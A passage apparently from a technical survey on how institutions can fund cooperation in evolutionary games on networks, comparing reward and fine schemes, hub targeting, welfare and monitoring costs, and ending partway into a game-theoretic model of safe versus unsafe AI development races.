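Experiments with people suggest that it can matter who occupies the hubs, which these models leave out. In *Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025), a different team from the lattice study's, had groups of 24 proposers and 24 responders play with changing partners, identified the six responders who demanded most, and then placed everyone on a fixed network. Offers averaged 47.9 out of 100 when these six had seven links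 each and the other responders had three. Offers were lower when the six had only three links, and lowest when all responders had four.

Nobody paid the six to reject low offers, and the proposers did not imitate them. More than 90 per cent of proposers chose roughly the offer that would earn them most given their neighbours' latest demands, so repeated rejections pushed them to offer more. Other responders who shared a proposer with one of the six could then demand more at no cost. An institution that wanted this effect would have to pay well-connected people for rejecting low offers. That is closest to the HH and LH target.

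An institution might also get some of the benefit without paying anyone, by choosing who makes the offers. *Eliciting Fairness in N-Player Network Games through Degree-Based Role Assignment* examines a version of the game in which a group votes on each proposal. Giving the proposer's role to agents with few links, which leaves well-connected agents among the voters, raised both the fairness of offers and the average payoff.

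## How should a fixed budget be split between hubs and other agents?

POP, NEB and NI all give every eligible agent the same amount, and differ only in who is eligible. An institution with a fixed budget could instead reward every cooperator in unequal amounts, or divide fines unequally among defectors. *Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* (Chen and Perc, 2014) tested this on BA networks of 1,000 to 10,000 agents. Equal shares worked best when cooperation created little value, and larger rewards for hubs worked best when it created more. The best way to divide fines also depended on whether agents compared accumulated or degree-normalised payoffs.

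### Sharing a pool by degree

The agents play a public goods game instead of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent and all its neighbours form a group, so an agent with k links belongs to k + 1 groups, its own and one around each neighbour. In each group, each cooperator puts 1 into a pot and defectors put in nothing. The pot is multiplied by a synergy factor r and shared equally among all members, including the defectors. Agents copy one another under the stochastic rule with K = 0.1.

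The institution has a budget of δ per member for each group, or gδ for a group of g agents. If it spends this on rewards, a cooperator with k links receives

$$\frac{k^{\alpha}}{\sum_j k_j^{\alpha}}\; g\delta$$

where the sum runs over all cooperators in the group. For fines, the formula is the same but the sum runs over the defectors. When α is zero, everyone gets an equal share. A positive α shifts the money towards well-connected agents, and a negative α shifts it towards agents with few links.

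For example, a group of four with δ = 0.6 has a budget of 2.4. Two members cooperate, and one has two links while the other has ten.

| | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the agent with two links | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Reward for the agent with ten links | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

All four members get the same amount from the pot, so a cooperator earns more from this group than a defector only if its reward exceeds the 1 it put in. With equal shares, both cooperators earn more than the defectors. With α = 1, the hub gets twice the reward it needs, and the small agent gets 0.6 too little. The same numbers apply to fines if these two agents are the defectors, because a fine has to exceed 1 to leave a defector worse off than a cooperator.

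Equal shares within each group still give hubs more in total. If everyone cooperates, each agent receives δ from every group it belongs to, so a hub with 50 links collects 51δ a round and an agent with two links collects 3δ.

The budget does not depend on α. For 1,000 agents with four links on average, it is 5,000δ a round. Chen and Perc therefore compare how much cooperation each split produces, rather than looking for the cheapest way to reach a target.

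### Rewards: equal shares or more for hubs

With accumulated payoffs and r = 1, defectors took over whenever δ was below 0.2, however the institution split the money. At δ = 0.5 the split decided the outcome:

| Who gets more | Result with rewards | Result with fines |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with few links (α < 0) | Mostly defectors | Only defectors |
| Nobody (α = 0) | Only cooperators | Only cooperators |
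| Hubs (α > 0) | Mostly cooperators | Only defectors |

With equal rewards, cooperators earned more than defectors with the same number of links, however many links they had. When hubs got more, cooperators with many links still earned more than their defecting counterparts, but those with few links earned less. The hubs led some of their neighbours with few links to cooperate, but not all.

At r = 2, the institution could reach full cooperation with δ = 0.3 by strongly favouring hubs. The hubs' income from the game helps explain the difference from r = 1. If everyone cooperates, a hub with 50 links earns 51 a round from the game at r = 2 and nothing at r = 1. When synergy is strong, rewards only have to get hubs cooperating, because hubs then earn enough from the game for others to copy them. At r = 1, neighbours see hubs earn little more than the reward.

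The case for equal shares is narrower than the paper's summary suggests. At r = 1 it holds only for medium budgets, because with a large budget δ, cooperation rose as the institution gave more to hubs. Contributions also create no value at r = 1, so the cooperation the institution pays for doesn't make the group richer.

Rewarding hubs achieves more here than it did with the threshold rules on BA networks, probably because hubs in this game need rewards to cooperate. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma most hubs cooperate without payment, whereas in this game defectors take over at both r = 1 and r = 2 if the budget is small.

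### Why misdirected fines do more damage

At r = 1, tilting fines towards either hubs or other agents led to complete defection, while tilting rewards towards hubs still left cooperators in the majority. Rewards make a cooperating hub richer, so its neighbours copy it, whereas fines make defecting hubs poorer without helping cooperating ones.

At r = 1, cooperating hubs lose more than cooperators with few links. If half of every group cooperates, a cooperator gets back about half of what it puts into each pot, a loss of 0.5. A hub with 50 links then loses about 25.5 a round, while an agent with two links loses only 1.5, so few agents will copy the hub. If the institution concentrates its fines on hubs, defectors with few links pay little and can earn more than anyone else, and defection spreads from them to the hubs. If it concentrates fines on agents with few links, defecting hubs escape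 the fines and defection spreads outwards from them.

At r = 2, cooperating hubs can have positive incomes while defecting hubs pay heavy fines. Cooperators then take over the hubs and spread from there, and at medium budgets cooperation rises steadily with α. If the budget for fines is large, cooperators win however the institution divides it.

### What changes when agents compare payoffs per link

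Degree-normalised payoffs take away the hubs' advantage. Suppose everyone cooperates at r = 3, so that each agent earns 2 from every group:

| | Agent with two links | Hub with 50 links |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated payoff | 6 | 102 |
| Degree-normalised payoff | 3.0 | 2.04 |

Chen and Perc divide an agent's payoff by its number of links, but an agent belongs to one more group than it has links. As a result, the small agent now has a higher payoff than the hub, and others are more likely to copy it.

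The best division of fines depends on r. At r = 3, in a narrow range of medium budgets, cooperation fell as the institution shifted fines towards hubs. When fines were concentrated on agents with few links, cooperators took over those positions first and then spread to the hubs. When fines were concentrated on hubs, most defectors paid nothing, because most agents have few links, and defection kept spreading from these defectors. At r = 1 and r = 2, equal fines still worked best at some medium budgets.

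Chen and Perc conclude that the best way to distribute rewards does not depend on how agents calculate payoffs. Stronger synergy does favour larger rewards for hubs under both calculations, but at r = 1, equal rewards were best at medium budgets with accumulated payoffs and at high budgets with degree-normalised ones. Chen and Perc's closing advice, to reward influential cooperators strongly and punish poorly connected defectors leniently, also conflicts with their result for fines under degree-normalised payoffs. An institution therefore has to know how agents calculate payoffs before deciding whom to fine most.

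### Calculating a separate incentive for each agent

A single exponent is a crude way to divide money. Aurachman and Punzo (2026), in *Node-Wise Dynamic Optimal Control for Evolutionary Games on General Multilayer Networks*, instead calculate an incentive for every agent at every moment. In their model an agent can cooperate partially, at any level x_i between 0 and 1. Agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma on one network and influence one another's strategies on another, which may have different links. The institution chooses an incentive u_i for each agent, which can combine a reward for cooperating with a fine for defecting. It minimises

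$$J=\int_0^{t_f}\frac{1}{2}\sum_i u_i^2\,dt$$

where t_f is the time at which every agent has reached a level close to full cooperation.

The cost index squares spending, as does the one Wang and colleagues used for uniform incentives, so concentrating money on hubs is expensive.

Aurachman and Punzo solve the problem with the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a standard tool for finding the cheapest way to steer a system. With G for the effect of incentives on the agents' strategies and f for the change that would happen without them, the solution is

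$$u^*=-2\,G^{\top}(GG^{\top})^{-1}f$$

The formula requires GG^⊤ to have an inverse. In that case the network terms in G and f cancel, which leaves

$$u_i^*=-2\,\bigl(k\,x_i+l\,(1-x_i)\bigr)$$

An agent gains k by cooperating instead of defecting when its partner cooperates, and l when its partner defects. Both are negative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the main simulations k is −1 and l is −1.5, so the incentive is 3 − x_i. An agent at x_i = 0.1 gets 2.9 and an agent at x_i = 0.9 gets 2.1, whether it has one link or nine.

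Aurachman and Punzo say that an agent's incentive depends on its position in the network. Under their condition, position matters only through its effect on how fast the agent's cooperation changes. They also report that some agents may be rewarded and others punished, but their simplified formula gives every agent a positive incentive. By their definition, a fine for defecting and a reward for cooperating both raise u_i, so a negative u_i would encourage defection.

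The formula therefore gives hubs no priority, although in the model an incentive for a hub directly affects more agents. Each agent responds to the average of its own incentive and its neighbours' incentives. On a star with one hub and nine leaves, the hub's incentive has a weight of one half in every leaf's average. A leaf's incentive has a weight of one half in its own average and one tenth in the hub's, and it has no direct effect on the other leaves.

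Aurachman and Punzo's derivation does not show that ignoring hubs is cheapest. In one step, they conclude that because a product is zero, one of its two factors must be zero. That is valid in a well-mixed population, where both factors are numbers, but on a network they are vectors, whose product can be zero when neither of them is. The optimisation also leaves out the agents' tendency to conform to their neighbours, which the simulations include. In their summary, Aurachman and Punzo call the result a "candidate".

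The simulations used networks of ten agents. In one of them, Aurachman and Punzo compared the formula with a constant incentive of 1.6 for every agent until all had reached 95 per cent cooperation, and the formula had the lower total of squared incentives. But 1.6 is barely above the 1.5 needed when nobody cooperates, so it works slowly. The well-mixed version of the model, in which everyone gets the same incentive, shows how much this matters. Going from 46 per cent cooperation, the average starting level in the simulations, to 95 per cent gives these costs:

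| Incentive | Cost index J |
|---|---|
| Constant 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Constant 2.2 | 7.0 |
| Formula, 3 − x | 6.9 |

Nearly all of the saving there comes from paying more and finishing sooner. If k and l are equal, the formula itself gives a constant incentive. Wang, Cao and Chen (2023) also gave a constant incentive for complete and regular networks in *Optimally combined incentive for cooperation among interacting agents in population games*.

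### Which agents would have to cooperate?

Another line of research leaves out payments. In *Towards Optimal Control of Evolutionary Games on Networks*, Riehl and Cao (2017) look for the smallest set of agents to whom an institution must assign a strategy, such as cooperation, for the whole network to adopt it. Models of AI races also use committed agents like these.

Suppose everyone defects in a star with one hub and six leaves, b is 1.8, and agents accumulate payoffs and copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. The smallest set of agents the institution can commit to make everyone cooperate is the hub and two leaves. If it commits only the hub, the hub earns nothing while each leaf earns 1.8, so no leaf copies it. With two leaves committed as well, the hub earns 2 and the other four leaves copy it. If payoffs are divided by each agent's number of neighbours, the hub never earns more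 than 1, and the institution has to commit all seven agents.

Riehl and Cao give exact solutions for stars and for complete networks, where every agent is linked to every other. Their general method is practical only for small networks, because the number of possible sets of agents grows very quickly with network size. For larger networks, they designed a fast approximation that combines a spanning tree with an algorithm that tracks how the strategy spreads. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all agents without forming loops. The approximation also performed well on other networks in their simulations.

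On a grid, a block of four committed cooperators can be enough. *Convergence Analysis and Strategy Control of Evolutionary Games with Imitation Rule* (2023) concludes that this is the smallest such set if each cooperator in the block earns more than a defector next to it. This condition holds in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma at b = 1.8, where each cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 1.8.

In both results, the researchers measure cost by the number of agents, so a hub costs as much as a leaf. They also assume that the institution can make an agent cooperate. Payments cannot always do this, because under imitation an institution that rewards only cooperators has nobody to pay if everyone defects.

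### Choosing agents and amounts together

An institution that uses rewards instead of committed agents has to choose both whom to pay and how much. *Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* (Riehl, Ramazi and Cao, 2017) presents a method that chooses one agent at a time. For each candidate, it calculates the smallest reward that would convert at least one neighbour, then simulates how far the new behaviour would spread. It picks the agent with the largest spread per unit of reward, and repeats this until everyone has switched.

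They compared it with simpler rules on networks made by placing agents at random in a square and linking those close together. The table gives the mean incentive required.

| Whom the institution pays next | Networks of various sizes | 20 agents, various densities | 20 agents, various payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random agent | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| The agent with the most links | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.120 |
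| The agent with the largest spread per unit of reward | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Best possible choice, by exhaustive search | not computed | 0.063 | 0.116 |

Choosing agents by degree cost at most 5 per cent more than the best possible choice, while choosing them at random cost 23 to 37 per cent more. Targeting was also much cheaper than offering everyone the same reward, but the saving shrank as the networks grew.

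*Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (2022) extends the approach to networks in which some agents imitate and others choose their own best response. It treats targeting mainly as a choice of which agents to pay and in what order. Once the institution has picked an agent, the payoffs in that agent's neighborhood determine the smallest sufficient reward.

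The order of payments matters on the star too. Suppose the hub defects and three of the six leaves cooperate, so that the hub earns 5.4. With a reward of 6 for each eligible agent, NEB cost 24. The institution can instead first pay one cooperating leaf 5.5. The hub copies that leaf, while the two unpaid cooperators copy the hub's earlier defection. In the next round, the hub earns 1 from its one cooperating neighbour. The institution then pays the hub 0.9, raising its total to 1.9, just above the defectors' 1.8, so they all copy it. The two payments total 6.4, about a quarter of what NEB cost.

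The results for networks of imitators do not carry over to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Riehl and colleagues assume that agents earn most when their neighbours behave as they do, so an agent who adopts the desired behaviour never lowers the earnings of those who already show it or raises the earnings of those who don't. They prove that in such games, once a population has settled, offering rewards never makes anyone abandon the desired behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains b whenever a neighbour starts to cooperate, so a reward can make defection more attractive to copy, as it did around the hubs on BA networks.

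## What do the cost figures leave out?

The totals so far count only the money an institution hands out. They leave out what the population gains, what it costs to find out whom to pay, how agents respond when they misjudge payoffs or know the rule, and who supplies the money.

### Is the population better off?

Nguyen and colleagues judge incentives by social welfare, which they define as the population's total payoff minus the institution's spending. If spending θ raises the recipient's payoff by aθ, where a is the efficiency factor, welfare changes by (a − 1)θ. At a = 1, the payment just moves money from the institution to the agent, so welfare depends only on the payoffs from the games.

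This changes how long a scheme takes to recover what was spent on it. The institution on the BA network had to pay three cooperators 5 each before the defector between them would copy one of them. Each of the three links then yields 2 instead of 1.8, so the population gains 0.6 a round. If the institution counts only its budget, that gain takes 25 rounds to match the 15 it spent. If it counts welfare, the gain is immediate at a = 1, while at a = 0.5 half of the 15 is lost and takes 12.5 rounds to make up.

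The measure also penalises waste only lightly. The payments that kept a defecting hub and its 50 neighbours in a cycle cost 37,250 over 75 rounds, but at a = 1 they do not reduce welfare. The only loss is that the games on those links yield about 5,200 less than they would if everyone cooperated.

Nguyen and colleagues tested POP and NEB on the lattice that Han and colleagues had used. When the institution paid cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour, a reward of about 2.6 cost the least and one of about 3.0 gave the highest welfare, among rewards that brought cooperation above 90 per cent. Both are far below the 5.2 that deterministic imitation requires, so they presumably come from runs with stochastic imitation. A larger reward can be better for welfare because cooperation spreads faster and the extra money stays in the population.

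They found a similar gap when NEB covered every cooperator, but none when POP did, at efficiencies up to 1. The two schemes are identical when they cover every cooperator, so the difference probably comes from the imitation rule, which was deterministic in the POP runs.

The size of the welfare loss is unclear because the researchers rescaled their curves to run from 0 to 1, but it is probably small. Even with 1,000 isolated defectors on the grid, the population earns 39,200 a round, compared with 40,000 if everyone cooperates.

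### A welfare measure that stops too early

For well-mixed populations, Nguyen and colleagues calculate welfare in the same way as earlier work calculated cost, by adding up the rounds in which the population is mixed. In the donation game, each cooperator adds b − c to the total payoff in each round, so at a = 1 welfare is b − c times the expected number of cooperators, summed over those rounds. For the earlier example with three agents (b = 1.8, c = 1, β = 10), this gives:

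| Reward θ | Time with everyone cooperating | Welfare while the population is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.2 |
| 1.90 | 50% | 10.8 |
| 1.93 | 65% | 10.9 |
| 2.16 | 99.5% | 9.5 |
| 2.59 | 99.9999% | 9.0 |

By this measure the best reward is 1.93, and a reward that makes cooperation nearly universal is worse. But the sum stops as soon as everyone cooperates, so it covers fewer rounds for a scheme that gets there quickly. It leaves out the 2.4 a round that three cooperators earn between them for as long as they all cooperate. In the long run, the population earns nearly 2.4 a round with a reward of 2.16 and only about 1.6 with a reward of 1.93.

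The same problem affects the main result of *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, which extends the analysis to fines. It proves that the reward that maximises welfare is either zero or close to Δ/a, where Δ is a defector's payoff advantage. At a reward of exactly Δ/a, the population cooperates only half the time. With 100 agents, b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, the best reward is zero under weak selection. Once selection passes a critical strength, the best reward jumps and then approaches 1.28. If a is above 1, every payment adds more to welfare than the institution spends, so welfare grows without limit as the institution pays more.

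Fines can cost the institution less than rewards and still leave welfare lower. A fine costs the institution θ and takes âθ from a defector, where â is the efficiency of fines, so welfare falls by (1 + â)θ. In the three-agent example with θ = 2.16, fines cost the institution 21.1, less than rewards do. But they also take 21.1 from the defectors, so welfare during the mixed period is about −33, compared with 9.5 for rewards.

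In a population of 100, if rewards and fines are equally efficient and that efficiency is at least 9 per cent, a reward produces at least as much welfare as a fine that changes the payoff gap by the same amount. The best fine was often zero, so the researchers used a benefit 25 times the cost of cooperating to show a case where it was not.

An institution that cares about welfare may therefore prefer rewards even when fines would cost it less. The choice matters less if cooperation lasts, because the three cooperators make up the loss of 33 in about 14 rounds. In this model, full cooperation lasts much longer than that.

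Total welfare also does not measure how the money is distributed. Rewarding hubs gives money to agents who already earn far more than the rest, and a unit paid to a hub counts as much as a unit paid to an agent with two links. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* suggests adding measures of inequality. Neither welfare study covers networks with hubs.

### What does it cost to know whom to pay?

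Cimpeanu and colleagues note that NEB requires more information than NI. They call this a hidden cost in some applications and leave it out of their totals.

A rough calculation shows how much the cost of monitoring could matter. In the fairness study, making 90 per cent of offers fair on a BA network cost about 140,000 with payments to 14 hubs and about 110,000 with NEB. Suppose the institution also pays a fixed amount each time it checks one agent's behaviour in one round. Over 500 rounds, it makes 7,000 checks if it watches only the hubs and a million if it watches all 2,000 agents.

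| Cost of one check | Hub scheme, total | Neighbourhood scheme, total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.01 | 140,070 | 120,000 |
| 0.03 | 140,210 | 140,000 |
| 0.10 | 140,700 | 210,000 |

A cost of 0.03 per check is enough to erase the advantage. That is 1.5 per cent of the roughly 2 that an average agent in a fair population earns each round. At the 99 per cent standard, hub payments cost about 400,000 more than NEB, so the hub scheme would be cheaper only if a check cost more than about 0.4.

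The institution can reduce these costs. NEB made the population fair within a short period, so the institution might need to watch everyone for only 50 rounds and could then rely on a small sample. That would raise the break-even cost at the 90 per cent standard to about 0.3. The approach would not work if unfair agents kept appearing at random, because the institution would have to find each one.

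POP reduces the cost of observation only if the reward reaches cooperators automatically, as a discount on some desirable product would. Under POP, the overall level of cooperation is enough to decide when to pay, but an institution that pays cooperators individually has to know who they are. If it also has a map of the network, it can work out how many cooperators are in each neighbourhood without further observation.

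In that case, the lattice study of fairness gives another break-even point. When 1 per cent of agents switched strategy at random, POP cost about 975 a round and NEB about 12. Checking all 10,000 agents would cancel NEB's saving if each check cost about 0.096, almost as much as the 0.1 reward in that POP scheme.

Combining NEB with a minimum number of links can also require much less observation than NEB alone. Cimpeanu and colleagues say that it never requires more. If only agents with at least nine links qualify, about 7 per cent of agents remain, and they have about 30 per cent of all link ends. An institution that checks neighbours link by link would therefore make about 70 per cent fewer checks.

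### When agents misjudge one another's payoffs

Every agent in the models so far sees others' payoffs correctly. *Efficiency of cooperation incentives in evolutionary population games under payoff-observation errors* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Cooperators see a defector's payoff as (1 − α) times its true value, and defectors see a cooperator's payoff as (1 − β) times its true value. Agents underestimate the other type's payoff when the relevant parameter is positive and overestimate it when the parameter is negative.

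The agents play the donation game in a large well-mixed population under weak selection. The institution sets an incentive u and divides it between a reward of pu for cooperating and a fine of (1 − p)u for defecting. With x as the share of cooperators, the cheapest incentive is

$$u^*=\frac{2\,[(2-\beta)c-(\alpha-\beta)bx]}{2-\alpha+(\alpha-\beta)p}$$

Without errors, this reduces to 2c, as in the earlier work on uniform incentives. With errors, the cheapest incentive changes as cooperation spreads, unless α and β are equal.

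Errors can also change where the population ends up. Without them, any incentive above c leads to full cooperation and any incentive below c leads to full defection. With b = 2, c = 1 and p = 0.5, two other outcomes become possible:

- If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, cooperators underestimate defectors more than defectors underestimate cooperators. An incentive of 0.8 then leads to full cooperation if more than about 68 per cent of agents cooperate at the start, and to full defection if fewer do.
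- If α = 0.5 and β = 0.7, defectors underestimate more. An incentive of 1.1, which would be sufficient without errors, leaves the population stuck at 60 per cent cooperation.

The paper's abstract stresses that errors can lower the cost of incentives. The theorem behind this claim allows them to raise it as well, depending on whose payoffs agents misjudge and in which direction. For a rise from 10 to 90 per cent cooperation, with the same b, c and p, the cost formula gives:

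| Cooperators see defectors' payoffs as | Defectors see cooperators' payoffs as | Cost relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of true value | 125% of true value | 87.5% |
| 125% of true value | 75% of true value | 112.5% |
| 50% of true value | 50% of true value | 133% |
| 150% of true value | 150% of true value | 80% |

In the first two rows, bias lowers the cost if it favours cooperators and raises it by the same amount if it favours defectors. In the last two rows, both sides make the same error, which changes only how fast agents respond to payoffs.

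Wang and colleagues also searched for the errors that save the most money. They found that savings are greatest in the extreme case, in which cooperators see defectors as earning nothing and defectors see cooperators as earning double. For the values used in their figures, b = 2 and c = 1, this case lies outside the range their analysis covers. Their cost index also squares spending, so its percentages do not apply to the simple totals in the network studies.

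Proportional errors of this size would probably matter less around hubs. A neighbour earning 8 copies a defecting hub that earns 90 even if it perceives the hub's payoff as only a tenth of its true value. Errors are more likely to change who copies whom among agents with few links, whose payoffs are close together.

### When agents know the rule

Wang and colleagues assume that errors are unintentional, and note that the best scheme and its cost could change if agents manipulated what others see. Cimpeanu and colleagues point out that agents who know an institution is intervening may change their behaviour to qualify for rewards or avoid sanctions. They cite Cimpeanu and Han's earlier paper, *Making an example* (2020), on this point, but leave such reactions out of their own model.

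On the lattice, agents could exploit the reward rule at the institution's expense. Suppose the institution offers 5.5 to any cooperator with at least one defecting neighbour. While everyone cooperates, each agent earns 4 and the institution pays nothing. If one agent defects, it earns 7.2 and its four neighbours earn 8.5 each, so all five are better off, and the institution pays 22. If agents only copied their neighbours, this would end after one round, but agents who understood the rule could take turns defecting to keep collecting the reward.

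In the worst case, one agent in five would defect, and every cooperator would have exactly one defecting neighbour. The institution would then pay 8,000 cooperators a total of 44,000 a round, not much less than the 55,000 it would cost to pay everyone. The average agent would earn 8.24 instead of 4, so nobody would have much reason to stop the payments.

POP gives agents a similar reason to limit cooperation. In the well-mixed example with 100 agents and a reward of 5, the institution stopped paying once more than 91 agents cooperated. A 92nd cooperator would add 0.02 to each other agent's payoff, but the existing cooperators would each lose their reward of 5.

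NI is harder to exploit through behaviour, since an agent gets nothing for having defecting neighbours, but it gives agents a reason to form more links. In the scheme that paid ten hubs 17.78 a round, only one or two links would typically separate the tenth-ranked hub from the eleventh. An extra link is worth about 0.5 a round in a fair population, plus another 17.78 if it moves an agent into the top ten. The models keep the network fixed, so they leave out this response.

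Awareness of fines can help the institution. A defector who knows it will lose 2.16 to a fine and gain only 1.90 by defecting has a reason to cooperate before the institution has to fine anyone. The institution therefore spends least on a credible fine when it deters the most defectors, but spends most on rewards when many agents respond to them.

### Who pays into the budget?

In all of these models, the money comes from outside the population. Cimpeanu and colleagues note that if the population has to raise the money, deciding who contributes is itself a social dilemma. Everyone benefits from more cooperation, whether or not they paid for it.

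A compulsory flat levy would not change the results, because it lowers every payoff equally and both imitation rules depend only on differences between payoffs. The cheapest neighbourhood scheme on the lattice cost 220,000, or 22 for each of the 10,000 agents, which is what an agent earns in five and a half rounds when everyone cooperates.

Voluntary contributions would not last. If contributors pay 1 a round, an agent who pays nothing earns 1 more than an otherwise identical neighbour. At the usual level of noise, the neighbour will almost certainly copy that agent. Cimpeanu and colleagues list several remedies studied by others, including fines for non-contributors, democratic votes, prior commitments and combinations of rewards and punishments.

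The institution could also get agents to do some of the rewarding and punishing. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* examines this with four strategies. Agents can be plain cooperators, defectors, punishers or rewarders. Punishers cooperate and pay ε to take δ from a defecting partner, while rewarders cooperate and pay ε to give δ to a cooperating partner. Both face the same problem as contributors to a budget, because plain cooperators benefit from the punishing and rewarding without paying for it.

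The researchers simulated 10,000 agents on a lattice under stochastic imitation, varied ε and δ between 0 and 3, and set the institution's incentive at 1. The effect depended on whom the institution targeted:

| Target | Effect of rewards on cooperation | Effect of fines on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cooperators | None, or a faster decline | Not tested |
| Defectors | Not tested | Largest increase |
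| Punishers | Large increase | Cooperation nearly disappears |
| Rewarders | Less than rewarding punishers | Falls below the level without an institution |
| Punishers and rewarders | Largest increase | Cooperation nearly disappears |

Rewarding punishers and rewarders together worked best. Also rewarding plain cooperators made the result worse, probably because it restored their advantage over the agents who bear the cost of enforcement. Fining punishers was very harmful because they are cooperators too, and without them little deters defection.

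The choice of target mattered only when peer incentives were strong. At ε = 0.6, cooperation fell towards zero under every reward and fine when δ was 0.4 or 1, and the schemes differed only at δ = 3. Defectors survived in every case, and even the best scheme of fines kept less than a third of the initial cooperation.

The best target also depends on the goal. Punishers did more for cooperation, but rewarders did more for welfare. At ε = 0.6 and δ = 3, each act of punishment reduces total payoff by 3.6, while each act of reward increases it by 2.4. The researchers advise institutions to fine defectors first and, if the budget allows, to reward rewarders, although paying rewarders alone did little for cooperation.

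The model assumes that the institution's money comes from outside, so paying enforcers leaves open the question of who funds it. Every agent on the lattice has four neighbours, so the results don't establish whether well-connected enforcers are worth more. They would be expensive to support. A punishing hub with 50 defecting neighbours would spend 30 a round at ε = 0.6, and a flat reward of 1 would cover almost none of that.

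## What happens when the most connected developers in an AI race model are made safe?

In the Ultimatum Game, fixing the behaviour of the largest hub on a BA network was enough to make the whole population split equally. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) tried this in a model of developers racing to build AI. They made the best-connected developers always act safely, starting with the largest hub, and let everyone else copy their neighbours. In a short race with a moderate risk of disaster, fixing the first few hubs made the network much safer. In a long race, fixing one hub among 1,000 developers was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

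### The race game

The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two developers race to complete W steps and win a prize B, which stands for supremacy in some area of AI. In every round they also share a market worth b, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c in each round and completes one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and completes s steps, where s is more than 1.

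Unsafe developers run two risks. In each round that a developer skips precautions, others find out with probability p_fo, and it earns nothing from the market that round. A developer that always skips precautions also has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned in the race. Skipping them half the time halves this probability. The network study includes only developers that always comply and developers that never do.

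The average market income per round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | −c + b/2 | −c + (1−p_fo)·b/(s+1) + p_fo·b |
| **Unsafe** | (1−p_fo)·sb/(s+1) | (1−p_fo²)·b/2 |

Suppose c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and the detection probability is 0.5. A safe developer then earns 1 against a safe rival. Against an unsafe rival it earns 1.8 on average, because half the time the rival is detected and the safe developer gets the whole market. An unsafe developer earns 1.2 on average against a safe rival and 1.5 on average against an unsafe one. The 1.5 comes from earning 2 if both escape detection, 4 if only it escapes, and nothing if it is detected.

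The prize is much larger. If B is 10,000 and W is 100, two safe developers split the prize after 100 rounds, which is worth 50 a round to each. An unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds. It therefore earns 150 a round from the prize if it beats a safe rival, and 75 if it ties with an unsafe one. With a disaster risk of 0.5, it keeps only half of its income on average:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
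|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 50 + 1 = 51 | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.5 × (150 + 1.2) = 75.6 | 0.5 × (75 + 1.5) = 38.25 |

An unsafe developer earns more than a safe one whatever its rival does, but two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones. The race is therefore a strict Prisoner's Dilemma in which developing safely counts as cooperating. The dilemma is harsh because a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns almost nothing.

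### When do individual and collective interest part?

The answer depends on the disaster risk and on the length of the race. Han and colleagues call a race early when the prize, spread over the rounds, far outweighs the market, as in the example. In an early race, the market is small enough to ignore. Two safe developers then earn more than two unsafe ones if

$$\frac{B}{2W}>(1-p_r)\,\frac{sB}{2W}\quad\text{or}\quad p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

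Imitation in a well-mixed population favours safety under a different condition. Suppose half of all developers are safe. A safe developer earns B/2W from safe rivals and nothing from unsafe ones. An unsafe developer earns sB/W from safe rivals and sB/2W from unsafe ones, both reduced by the disaster risk p_r. Safe behaviour therefore tends to spread if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5 the two limits are 0.33 and 0.78, which leaves three zones:

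| Disaster risk | Unsafe developer earns against a safe rival | Unsafe developer earns against an unsafe rival | Better for the developers as a group | What imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 136.1 | 68.9 | Everyone unsafe | Unsafe |
| 0.4 | 90.7 | 45.9 | Everyone safe | Unsafe |
| 0.5 | 75.6 | 38.3 | Everyone safe | Unsafe |
| 0.65 | 52.9 | 26.8 | Everyone safe | Unsafe |
| 0.8 | 30.2 | 15.3 | Everyone safe | Safe |

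Han and colleagues call the top row the innovation zone, the middle three rows the dilemma zone and the last row the compliance zone. They argue that regulation helps only in the dilemma zone, changes nothing in the compliance zone and makes developers worse off in the innovation zone.

The innovation zone exists because the model rewards finishing sooner, so the case for leaving it alone depends on that assumption. Two safe developers each finish the race with 5,100 after 100 rounds, while two unsafe developers who avoid disaster each reach the same amount in 67. With a disaster risk of 0.1, each unsafe developer's expected payoff is only 4,590, which is less than a safe developer gets in total but more per round.

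It also leaves out people outside the race, whose losses do not count in "collective" payoffs. Han and colleagues did check that their early-race results hold when racing developers share the losses from a disaster. At a disaster risk of 0.1, losses to outsiders of 11,900 per disaster, slightly more than the prize, would be enough to make safe development better overall.

### The dilemma reverses in a long race

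In a late race the prize is so far off that it hardly matters. If W is a million, the whole prize is worth 0.01 a round, and developers live off the market. Cimpeanu and colleagues set the detection probability at 0.6 for their late race. The payoffs are then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1.01 | 2.04 |
| **Unsafe, disaster risk 0.3** | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| **Unsafe, disaster risk 0.1** | 0.88 | 1.16 |

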